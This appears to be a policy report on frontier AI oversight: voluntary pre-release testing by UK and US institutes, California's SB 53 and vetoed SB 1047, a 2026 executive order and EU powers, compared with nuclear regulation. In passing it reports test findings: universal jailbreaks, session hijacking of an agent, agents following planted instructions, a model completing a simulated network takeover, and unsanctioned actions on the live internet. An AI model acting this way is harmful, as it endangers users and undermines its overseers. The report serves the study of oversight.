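# Frontier AI safety oversight: voluntary testing, state laws and the nuclear comparison

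## Three ways to oversee a dangerous technology

Frontier AI safety oversight means checking the companies that build the most capable AI models. Governments do most of it, with some help from outsiders. In 2023, Britain and the United States set up government bodies to test models with the developers' consent. Since 2025, several US states have also passed laws that require developers to publish and report information. Neither arrangement requires a company to get permission before it releases a model. Nuclear regulators have had that kind of authority over reactors for decades, and much of the current debate is about whether AI needs something similar.

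### Frontier models and the harms at issue

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at the limit of current capability. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as Senate Bill 53 or SB 53, sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations of training, including any later fine-tuning. The statute's text is reproduced in an online archive of AI laws as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A chip that does a million billion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach the threshold; a hundred thousand of them running at full speed would take twelve days. The amount of computation is only a rough guide to danger, but a company can calculate it before training starts, when there is no finished model to test.

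A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, such a model. The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which also had revenue above 500 million dollars in the previous year.

The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or escaping the control of its developer or user. Information that anyone could find elsewhere in similar form does not count. Deepfakes, privacy and lost jobs fall outside the definition, though other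 laws deal with some of them.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), notes that AI models have already found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and broken into outside databases. It is much harder for an outsider to judge how close such events come to a catastrophe.

The developer holds the model and can run a new system internally before anyone else knows it exists. The version it eventually sells has safeguards that refuse dangerous requests, so an outsider who meets a refusal learns very little about what the model could do without them. This is why developers often give government testers a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, as CAISI, the US testing centre, explained in May 2026. The developer also holds the test results and, where no law applies, decides which to publish. California's legislature found that voluntary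 publication had been too uneven to protect the public.

Expertise is the third thing that developers hold, and perhaps the hardest for a government to acquire. The pool of experts is small, as the later careers of people who worked on *Trust but Verify* suggest. One writer has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined the developer Anthropic, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI. Ziosi calls the result an evidence dilemma. A government may lock in rules that do not work if it acts early, or face a disaster before it acts if it waits for proof.

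### The ladder of constraint

Forms of regulation differ in who writes the standard, who checks that a company meets it, and who can stop a release. They fall into five levels, ranked by how tightly they bind the company.

The loosest form of oversight is the company promise. The company writes the standard, checks its own work and decides alone whether to release a model. The most elaborate promise so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, signed by the heads of several large AI companies. According to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026), the signatories promised to keep internal monitoring teams, commission outside assessments and create independent board committees to read the results. The accord is voluntary and "morally binding", so a company that ignores it breaks no law.

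In voluntary testing, a government body runs its own tests on a model that the developer has agreed to hand over. Officials may both write the standard and check models against it. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency sets a classified threshold for cyber capability and also decides which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because nobody outside can catch a mistake. Developers who take part give the government up to 30 days with a model above the threshold before its first release to selected partners. But developers can decline to take part, and they still decide whether to release the model.

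Mandatory disclosure laws list the subjects a developer must report on. The developer supplies the content and needs no one's approval to release a model. SB 53, for example, requires a large developer to publish the thresholds at which it would treat a capability as dangerous, and to keep to what it has published, but the developer picks the thresholds. The weak point is checking compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The advocacy group made this forecast before the law took effect, but the law's design makes it plausible.

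A mandatory audit gives an outside auditor the right to inspect the company. How much this adds depends on the standard the auditor applies. An auditor who checks a company's conduct against its own safety plan can show that the company followed the plan, but may not show whether the plan was adequate. Auditors do not normally stop releases themselves, but they give a board, a regulator or a court grounds to do so.

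Under a licensing system, it is illegal for a company to build or operate something until a regulator gives permission. The regulator sets the standard, and the company must show that it meets it. A power to block releases is milder because the company may go ahead unless the government objects, so the government has to notice the danger before it can act. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators were drafting such a power, along with a duty of care for AI companies.

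This ranking orders forms of oversight by how tightly they constrain developers, which doesn't determine how much the government learns. A government tester with access to a model without safeguards on a classified network may learn far more than an official who reads a published summary, even though the tester has less legal authority. A country can also use several forms of oversight at once.

### Institutes, state laws and reactors

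National AI safety institutes are government bodies that test frontier models and research their risks, usually without power to compel a developer or block a release. The British one, now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is the model for several others. Its US counterpart, in the Commerce Department, was first called the AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations under agreements with developers. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* pointed out that it had no permanent legal standing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) said that by November it had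 no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

The state laws, by contrast, have legal force but little technical capacity behind them. California's SB 53 came first, and New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. SB 53 requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Under this approach, which Ziosi calls "trust but verify", companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check the claims.

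Nuclear regulation is the comparison case. In the United States, a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal agency, before it may operate a civil reactor. The NRC keeps inspectors at the plants year-round and can order a reactor to shut down. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, plant owners also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to review its members' plants, so strict licensing and self-policing have operated side by side for over forty years. The comparison is limited because a reactor stays where it was built and engineers can calculate much of its behaviour in advance, whereas anyone who holds an AI model's files can copy them and nobody can yet calculate what the model will do. The institutional design might still carry over to AI.

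The table puts one example on each rung. The audit example is SB 1047, a California bill that never became law.

| Rung | Example | Who writes the standard | Who checks | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company promises | White House Accord, 2026 | The company | The company and assessors it hires | The company |
| Voluntary testing | UK AISI and CAISSI | Government testers, for their own tests | Government testers, if the company agrees | The company |
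| Mandatory disclosure | California's SB 53 | The company, on subjects the law lists | State officials, with help from whistleblowers and the press | The company |
| Mandatory audit | California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | The company, in a written safety protocol | An outside auditor, every year | The company, at the risk of a lawsuit |
| Licensing | The NRC | The regulator | The regulator, before and during operation | The regulator |

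### SB 1047 and the events to autumn 2026

The last column of the table hardly changes until the final row, and SB 1047 is the closest a US state legislature has come to changing it for AI. The bill covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10^26 operations to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Before training a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and build in the ability to shut the model down fully and promptly, according to the official digest that CalMatters carries. Developers would have sent safety plans to the attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. The bill would also have required yearly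 outside audits and created a state Board of Frontier Models. OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley opposed it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) was that a rule aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used, and he wanted rules more firmly based on evidence. But he accepted that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that it might have to act alone.

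Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The legislature conceded in the text that smaller developers might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and left that for later legislation. The objection about size therefore applies to the law he signed almost as well as to the bill he vetoed. SB 53 omits the vetoed bill's shutdown duty, state board and compulsory audit. An earlier draft still had yearly audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Newsom had by then received the expert report he wanted, which may partly explain his change of mind, but the weight of the duties probably mattered more than the threshold.

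The main events so far:

- **November 2023:** The UK government founds its AI Safety Institute. The US institute dates from the same year.
- **2024:** OpenAI and Anthropic enter testing partnerships with the US institute. In September Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- **February and June 2025:** The British and then the US government drop "Safety" from their institutes' names.
- **July 2025:** The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, a vote that Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.
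- **September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, which takes effect on 1 January 2026.
- **December 2025:** Trump orders a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws.
- **May 2026:** Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI sign testing agreements with CAISI.
- **June to August 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409. The White House finishes a voluntary testing framework in August but keeps it from the public, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. In the House, two members introduce the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding certain duties for AI developers.
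- **September 2026:** AI companies sign the White House Accord. Newsom asks state agencies for recommendations on compulsory independent verification and kill switches, close relatives of what he had vetoed two years before; Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, describes the order.
- **November 2026:** Democrats win both houses of Congress. One of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors reworks it so that stricter state laws would survive, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

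At the start of December 2026 Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law.

### What "effective" means

A regulatory feature is effective here if it reveals something the government did not know, changes what a developer does, or reduces harm. A feature can generate activity without doing any of these.

Revelation is the easiest to show, but activity is weak evidence of it. The count of 40 evaluations shows that CAISI was active, but not how many evaluations revealed anything the developer had not already told the government. Better evidence would be a specific finding, such as a flaw that the company had missed and outside testers found.

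Showing that oversight changed a developer's conduct requires a comparison with what the developer would have done anyway. This is difficult for SB 53, because the legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. A framework on a company's website in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the law achieved anything. A delayed release or a repaired safeguard would be much stronger evidence if a record tied it to the test or the legal duty.

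Oversight is meant to reduce harm, but that reduction can hardly be measured yet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2 percent a year without a law and 1 percent with it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 82 percent without the law and 90 percent with it, so a decade without one would be very weak evidence that the law had worked. SB 53 has been in force for less than one year. Smaller incidents are more frequent and could serve as a proxy, as minor reactor faults do for nuclear regulators, but a rise in reported incidents may only mean that companies have become better at reporting them. California's first official summary of such incidents is not due until 2027.

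## Pre-release testing by national institutes

The British and American institutes have found flaws in the models that developers let them test, and the companies have repaired some of those flaws quickly. The events of 2026 only partly show whether a company would keep allowing tests after one went badly for it.

### How a voluntary test runs

National institutes test models under standing agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first US agreements in August 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these committed each company to giving the government access to its major new models before and after public release. The agreements had no provision for telling the public about the tests, and they did not cover the other frontier companies.

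Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their terms to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware described these five as all the major US frontier labs, though they don't include Meta. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, the older agreements already covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks. The new ones also allow testing in classified environments. This matters for weapons research because officials can't put secret questions to a model running on a company's ordinary servers. CAISI draws on specialists from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce and can keep testing a model after release.

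UK AISI's access to new models stems from the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, where leading developers agreed to let governments test them. But in April 2024, Politico reported that most of the companies had yet to give the institute a model before release. In a February 2024 account of its methods, the institute described itself as a secondary check, not a regulator, and said it did not aim to certify any system as safe.

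Testing a model without safeguards shows what it could do for someone who bypassed them or stole the model. To learn how hard the safeguards are to defeat, testers need them switched on, preferably with some information about how they work. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had given UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, model versions with some protections removed, and the internal reasoning of the monitor that looks for dangerous requests, none of which is available to ordinary customers.

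The institute chooses the tests. CAISI concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks. UK AISI uses several methods. The one that takes the fewest resources is an automated set of questions, which quickly gauges what a model knows. In red-teaming, experts attack the model or its safeguards by hand. An uplift study compares people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who attempt it without. In agent tests, the model is given tools and a goal and works alone.

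Agent tests are the least settled of these methods. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies them, pointed out in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that a tester who looks only at the result can miss how the model reached it. A model booking a flight may make a serious mistake along the way and still produce a correct booking. Testers therefore have to read the whole record of the model's steps, which takes far longer than marking an answer.

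Testers often have little time. CAISI announced no minimum testing period in May 2026. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days. One person who had tested GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, recalled that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing. The report covered OpenAI's staff and outside testers in general, so it doesn't show how much time the institutes had, but the same commercial pressure affects their testing.

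After testing, the institute tells the developer what it found. The developer may fix the flaw, add a safeguard, delay the release or do nothing, and it largely decides how much of its response to make public. CAISI describes the improvements that follow as voluntary.

### What the tests have found

CAISI counted more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released, but did not list the models or results. UK AISI said in December 2025 that it had tested more than 30 systems since it was founded. Published results with a clear design are much rarer.

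In December 2024, for example, the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1. The US institute gave it 40 cybersecurity exercises. o1 solved 18, while the best earlier model solved 14. It also solved three cryptography problems that none of the earlier models had solved. The exercises were publicly available, so some of the solutions may have been in a model's training data. Results like these help officials track how fast models are improving, but they don't show whether a model could carry out a whole attack.

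UK AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. One of them imitates a company's network. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a skilled person about 20 hours. In results the institute published in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, completing all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

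The institute also explained that the range was easier than a real target because nobody was defending the network and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. The three successes therefore show that a model can sustain a long attack on a weakly defended system, but they are poor evidence that it could do the same against a company with a competent security team. A government would still want this information before a release, and a developer's summary would be less credible.

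In later tests from 25 to 28 July 2026, UK AISI recorded unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 percent. If every run carried that chance independently, a tester who did only ten runs would miss this behaviour about four times in ten. The result also suggests that connecting a capable model to the internet for a test may cause the kind of harm the test is supposed to detect.

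The institute's findings on safeguards are somewhat more encouraging. In December 2025 it reported finding a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of dangerous requests, in every system it had tested. But for two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to defeat the protections against biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. Some developers had clearly improved their safeguards, though it isn't clear from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the institute's reports and how much the companies would have made anyway.

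### Repairs that followed

Accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2025 give stronger evidence that testing changes what developers do. OpenAI described CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a web browser and other tools on a customer's behalf. CAISI had early access, which helped it understand how the system was built, and then attacked the released version. Its testers found two previously unknown security flaws. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but the testers combined the flaws with another weakness and showed that an attacker could take over the agent's session in about 50 percent of attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

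The record of this case links a repair to a test, which a count of evaluations alone can't do. The case also shows the value of continuing to test after release, since early access alone did not produce the finding.

UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. OpenAI responded to some by changing its software, how it enforced its policies and how it trained its detection systems. Anthropic similarly reports that it gave both institutes repeated access to its classifiers, which screen requests and answers for dangerous content. The testers found several ways around them. Anthropic patched some weaknesses, and in one case redesigned part of the safeguard system because a patch would not have stopped related attacks.

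Both accounts come from the companies, which chose what to disclose and had an interest in appearing cooperative. Still, the details are specific enough to be credible, and they reflect poorly on the engineers who had dismissed the flaws. More importantly, the changes were repairs to safeguards, which cost a company little and improve its product. Neither company described cancelling or substantially delaying a release because an institute objected. The record from 2025 therefore shows that developers act on findings when their interests coincide with the tester's, which may be most of the time for security flaws. It doesn't show what they would do if a finding threatened an important launch.

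### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 the US government added a second testing track, run by its security agencies and covering only cyber capability. President Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up the system, in consultation with other officials. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through CAISI's parent institute.

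The system starts with a classified benchmark that measures what a model can do in advanced cyber operations. A model that passes a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Because the definition depends on capability rather than training computation, it could cover the small specialised models that worried Newsom and that the state laws don't cover. But developers can't work out for themselves whether a model is covered, because the threshold is secret and officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

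Under the order's voluntary framework, a developer may ask whether a model still in development is covered. After the government's period of up to 30 days, a covered model goes to "trusted partners", which are outside organisations that the developer and the government choose together. The public release may come later. A hospital, bank or water company with early access could look for weaknesses in its own systems before attackers had the same tool.

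An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The final order also rules out any reading that authorises a compulsory licence or clearance for new models.

The arrangement is only partly voluntary. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that developers can decline to hand over a model but can't opt out of the NSA's benchmark. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that a company can neither see nor contest the test that gives it the label. The order attaches no penalty to the label and gives the NSA no right to an unreleased model. If a developer refused, the agency would presumably have to wait for the public version, with its safeguards in place. But officials would know that a company with a dangerous model had declined to cooperate, and they could use their other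 powers in response.

The Federation of American Scientists had criticised the NSA's role in both writing the standard and judging who meets it. In October 2026, the federation proposed that research centres the government funds but does not run, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. However, they depend on contracts from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Their expertise might catch a technical mistake, but they would do less to protect a developer or the public from a decision the department strongly favoured.

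The order also has gaps in coverage. The Congressional Research Service warned that major developers might decline to take part, that the criteria might be too narrow, or that the review might be too short to find a risk. It added that a federal store of sensitive model details would attract attackers. The narrow scope is partly deliberate. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) explained that the tests measure offensive cyber capability. Dangerous help with biology would not bring a model to the threshold, so the government still depends on CAISI's separate agreements to detect that risk.

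### A framework that only participants can read

The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had completed the voluntary framework on time. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that officials went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies on 4 August. The White House did not release the document or the testing metrics to the public, and Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) noted that it did not disclose the start date either.

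There is a reasonable argument for keeping a benchmark secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid the label, and a foreign government that knew them would learn which capabilities American officials feared most. The order classifies the benchmark and threshold, presumably for these reasons. It does not classify the framework, which should cover confidentiality, the protection of intellectual property and the choice of trusted partners, among other matters. An official acknowledged to Axios that the framework is unclassified, but said that unclassified material need not be broadcast to everyone.

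Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details of the framework, leaving policymakers, researchers and allied governments to guess at them. It was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, asked four agencies for the documents on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Protect Democracy, 2026) lists its requests, which include the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme. The group did not ask for the classified benchmark. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reviewed the 132 pages of the first release in mid-September and found nearly everything blacked out.

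More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right also asked for the framework to be published that month, according to Semafor. The Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential but asked for the standards, requirements and structure. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it on 10 September. Later in September, the government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy but then declined to produce key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported around the start of November. Officials met the leading companies again on 3 December, but CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) described talks about a different document, the White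 House Accord.

Secrecy of this kind does practical harm even if the tests are good. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that it favours established companies, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A new company cannot prepare for rules it hasn't read. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) notes that outside researchers can't tell whether the review looks for the failure that let OpenAI's models break into the company Hugging Face in July. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* says that the leaked details seem to leave out many of the main safety concerns, but nobody outside can check this without the text.

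CAISI's results became less visible over the same months. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in June that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the order. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Senator Ted Budd raised the reported pause with the White House in his *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026) of 26 June. The centre was expected to continue its internal evaluations, but the Associated Press found in November that it had still not resumed publication. So far, only participants in the US system have read its rules.

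### The June directive and the meaning of consent

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed that it could act without a developer's agreement. It sent Anthropic a directive under export-control law, which normally restricts the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. Anthropic suspended worldwide access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, within ninety minutes. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the government had never before used that authority to control access to an AI model. Mythos 5 came back first for a small set of trusted partners, whose names and qualifications remain secret. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

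The complaint is one side's account in a lawsuit, but Forlini independently describes the main events. She adds that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again. The accounts of September 2025 describe no case like this, in which a developer withdrew and changed a finished product under government pressure. That pressure came through a legal order, and the voluntary agreements played no visible part.

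Other developers soon cooperated closely. The government worked with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google announced on 21 July that it had shared its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Protect Democracy alleges that OpenAI had also agreed privately in late June to distribute its most advanced models only to partners that the government had vetted. Both companies had just seen a competitor lose two products in an afternoon, so their cooperation after 12 June is weak evidence of what voluntary cooperation can achieve without a threat. They may well have cooperated anyway, since OpenAI had worked with government testers since 2024.

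The same doubt applies, though less strongly, to the May 2026 agreements. Tom's Hardware noted that they came one day after reports that the administration was considering mandatory reviews. The 2024 agreements are a better guide to what developers will accept under less pressure.

### How well voluntary access works

Supporters of voluntary testing say that it is fast. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent in one business day, and a regulator that had to issue a formal order and wait for an appeal would probably have taken longer. Speed also depends on a company's willingness to explain its systems. OpenAI and Anthropic gave testers prototypes and internal information that an outsider might not have known to request. A company that feared punishment for every flaw might supply only what the law required.

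Classified work and the testing of unsafeguarded models are also strong reasons to give governments access, but they support access in general more than voluntary access in particular, because a law could require a company to provide an unsafeguarded model in a secure facility. The advantage of voluntary agreements is that they gave governments this access years before any US legislature required it.

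Critics argue that a company can refuse testing. Few of the largest developers in the United States have refused outright, judging by the five agreements, but Britain's slow start shows that companies can promise access and then not provide it for months. The system covers other developers less well. An institute doesn't need permission to test a model whose files anyone can download, but it can begin only after release. CAISI tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek this way in 2025.

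The DeepSeek evaluation also illustrates the problem of selective publication. CAISI published detailed figures, including a finding that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the US models it tested to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. It has published much less about most of the American models it has examined. Part of the reason may be legitimate, since a tester who receives a model in confidence has a duty of some discretion to its developer. Readers therefore learn most about the companies that have no agreement with the tester, and the published record is a poor guide to the safety of the models most Americans use.

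The objection about short notice is reasonably strong. The executive order sets thirty days as a maximum, so a developer could offer three. Short notice matters because behaviour that appears in one run out of twelve, as in UK AISI's July results, takes many runs to detect and even more to understand. An institute could reduce the problem by testing earlier versions during training, as Anthropic allowed with its safeguards, but it would still need to check that the final version behaved the same way.

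The most serious weakness is the lack of any power over release, which the June directive only partly remedies. The government can evidently stop a product, but it used a law written for another purpose, published no criteria, and acted against a company with which it was already in dispute. Anthropic could not have known which test result would lead to a suspension, and its competitors cannot know either. Such an emergency power may prevent a disaster, but it gives developers little guidance on building a safer model.

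The Associated Press also reported a newer doubt from Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, who asked what role is left for government testers if companies are encouraged to evaluate themselves and hire outside firms. Government testers can probably still offer access to secrets, which a private firm can't easily match, and independence from the fees of a client that can dismiss evaluators whose findings it dislikes. Both advantages lose much of their value if the government's testers can't publish.

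### Compulsory access

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model without the developer's consent. The Commission may do so when a company's documents don't show whether it has complied with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. A warning from the Commission's panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and can require access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

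A developer that refuses risks a fine. The Commission can also require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers go well beyond those of UK AISI or CAISSI. But a developer can still put a model on the market without waiting for an evaluation, so this is not a system of pre-release approval. The Commission would usually start by requesting documents and asking questions, so a dangerous model might be in use for some time before anyone tested it.

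At the start of December 2026, the Commission's power to demand a model was four months old, too new to judge by results. Its likely advantage is that every developer selling in Europe knows it can't simply decline, even if it doesn't want to cooperate. But the Commission also needs people who know how to test the models, and the power doesn't provide them. Nor does the Commission have an intelligence agency like the NSA to contribute secret knowledge of cyber or weapons threats. If companies supply only what an order lists, European testers could end up understanding a model less well than their British colleagues, despite having a stronger legal position.

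Britain has considered combining the two approaches. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the government would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and the institute more independent of ministers. The promised bill has not become law, and UK AISI still depends on developers' consent. In the United States, members of Congress have proposed giving CAISI a permanent legal basis, and the Congressional Research Service lists a bill that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. Neither proposal had passed by December 2026.

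A legal right to test need not end the cooperation that produced the repairs of 2025. Nuclear inspectors have a right to enter a plant without the owner's invitation, yet much of their work is ordinary conversation with its engineers. The NRC publishes most of its safety inspection reports but withholds details that would help an attacker. An AI institute could do the same by publishing a summary of each test and keeping the dangerous details classified. That would address most of the complaints about the American framework with little loss of security. The technical standards that nuclear inspectors use to judge a plant would be harder to copy, because AI testers can measure many capabilities but have no agreed level at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

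## Industry promises and peer inspection

The companies that own American reactors set some of the standards those reactors have to meet. They have inspected one another's plants through INPO for more than forty years, and the scholar who studied this system most closely judged it a success. Chemical manufacturers also tried to regulate themselves, with much worse results. Comparing the two industries helps in judging how far to rely on AI developers' promises.

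### INPO after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped. A similar valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators in Pennsylvania.

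President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to find out what had gone wrong. The Kemeny Commission reported in October that the main problems were with people and organisations, including the NRC, more than with equipment. It recommended that the industry set its own standards for running plants and arrange independent evaluations of how well owners met them.

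The owners founded INPO before the end of the year. Devanney, a scathing critic of the NRC, points out that no law or executive order created INPO. But he thinks membership is voluntary only in theory, because an owner outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to insure a plant.

INPO sends teams that include experienced plant operators to every US plant. They watch the staff at work, identify strengths and weaknesses, and pass on good practice from other sites. INPO then gives the plant a score, with 1 as the best. The chief executives of the member companies see the scores when they meet, but the public never does. The head of a badly run plant is therefore embarrassed in front of the people whose opinion probably matters most to him. A poor score can also raise the owner's premium with the industry's mutual insurer.

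The companies that INPO inspects also govern it. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, which includes INPO's account of itself, the members elect the board each year, and at the time it consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member utilities. Such a board could easily settle for gentle inspections if the NRC did not give it a reason to be stricter. Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of INPO, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* reports that INPO had twice shown the NRC INPO's assessment of a member. The NRC then made its own inspection, and in one case ordered a shutdown.

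### How much credit INPO deserves

No US power reactor has had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island since 1979, and plants have become much more reliable. Rees concluded that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The industry spreads the credit more widely. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (American Nuclear Society, 2026), Place, speaking for INPO, gave most of the credit to the utilities' own staff. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's lobby group, NEI, credited the utilities' safety culture, a strong independent NRC, INPO, and the NRC's decision to concentrate on the largest risks.

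These causes are nearly impossible to separate. All the US operators joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its own rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning in response to the same accident. Owners had a financial motive too, since a reactor earns nothing during an unplanned shutdown, and many of the habits that prevent accidents also prevent shutdowns. INPO and the NRC still work closely together, and they jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

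Rees's conclusion is credible because INPO's inspectors know what to look for, its members care about their scores, and the NRC can act on a bad score. But nobody can say how safe American reactors would have been with the NRC's reforms alone.

### Responsible Care

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careless companies also harmed careful ones. Nash surveyed the environmental codes of US trade associations and found that associations regulate their members' environmental conduct only in industries that the public and government already distrust.

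The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted its Responsible Care programme in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Its roughly 180 members had to follow ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. But the codes set no level of performance. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could choose by how much, and it could in theory comply by using less office paper.

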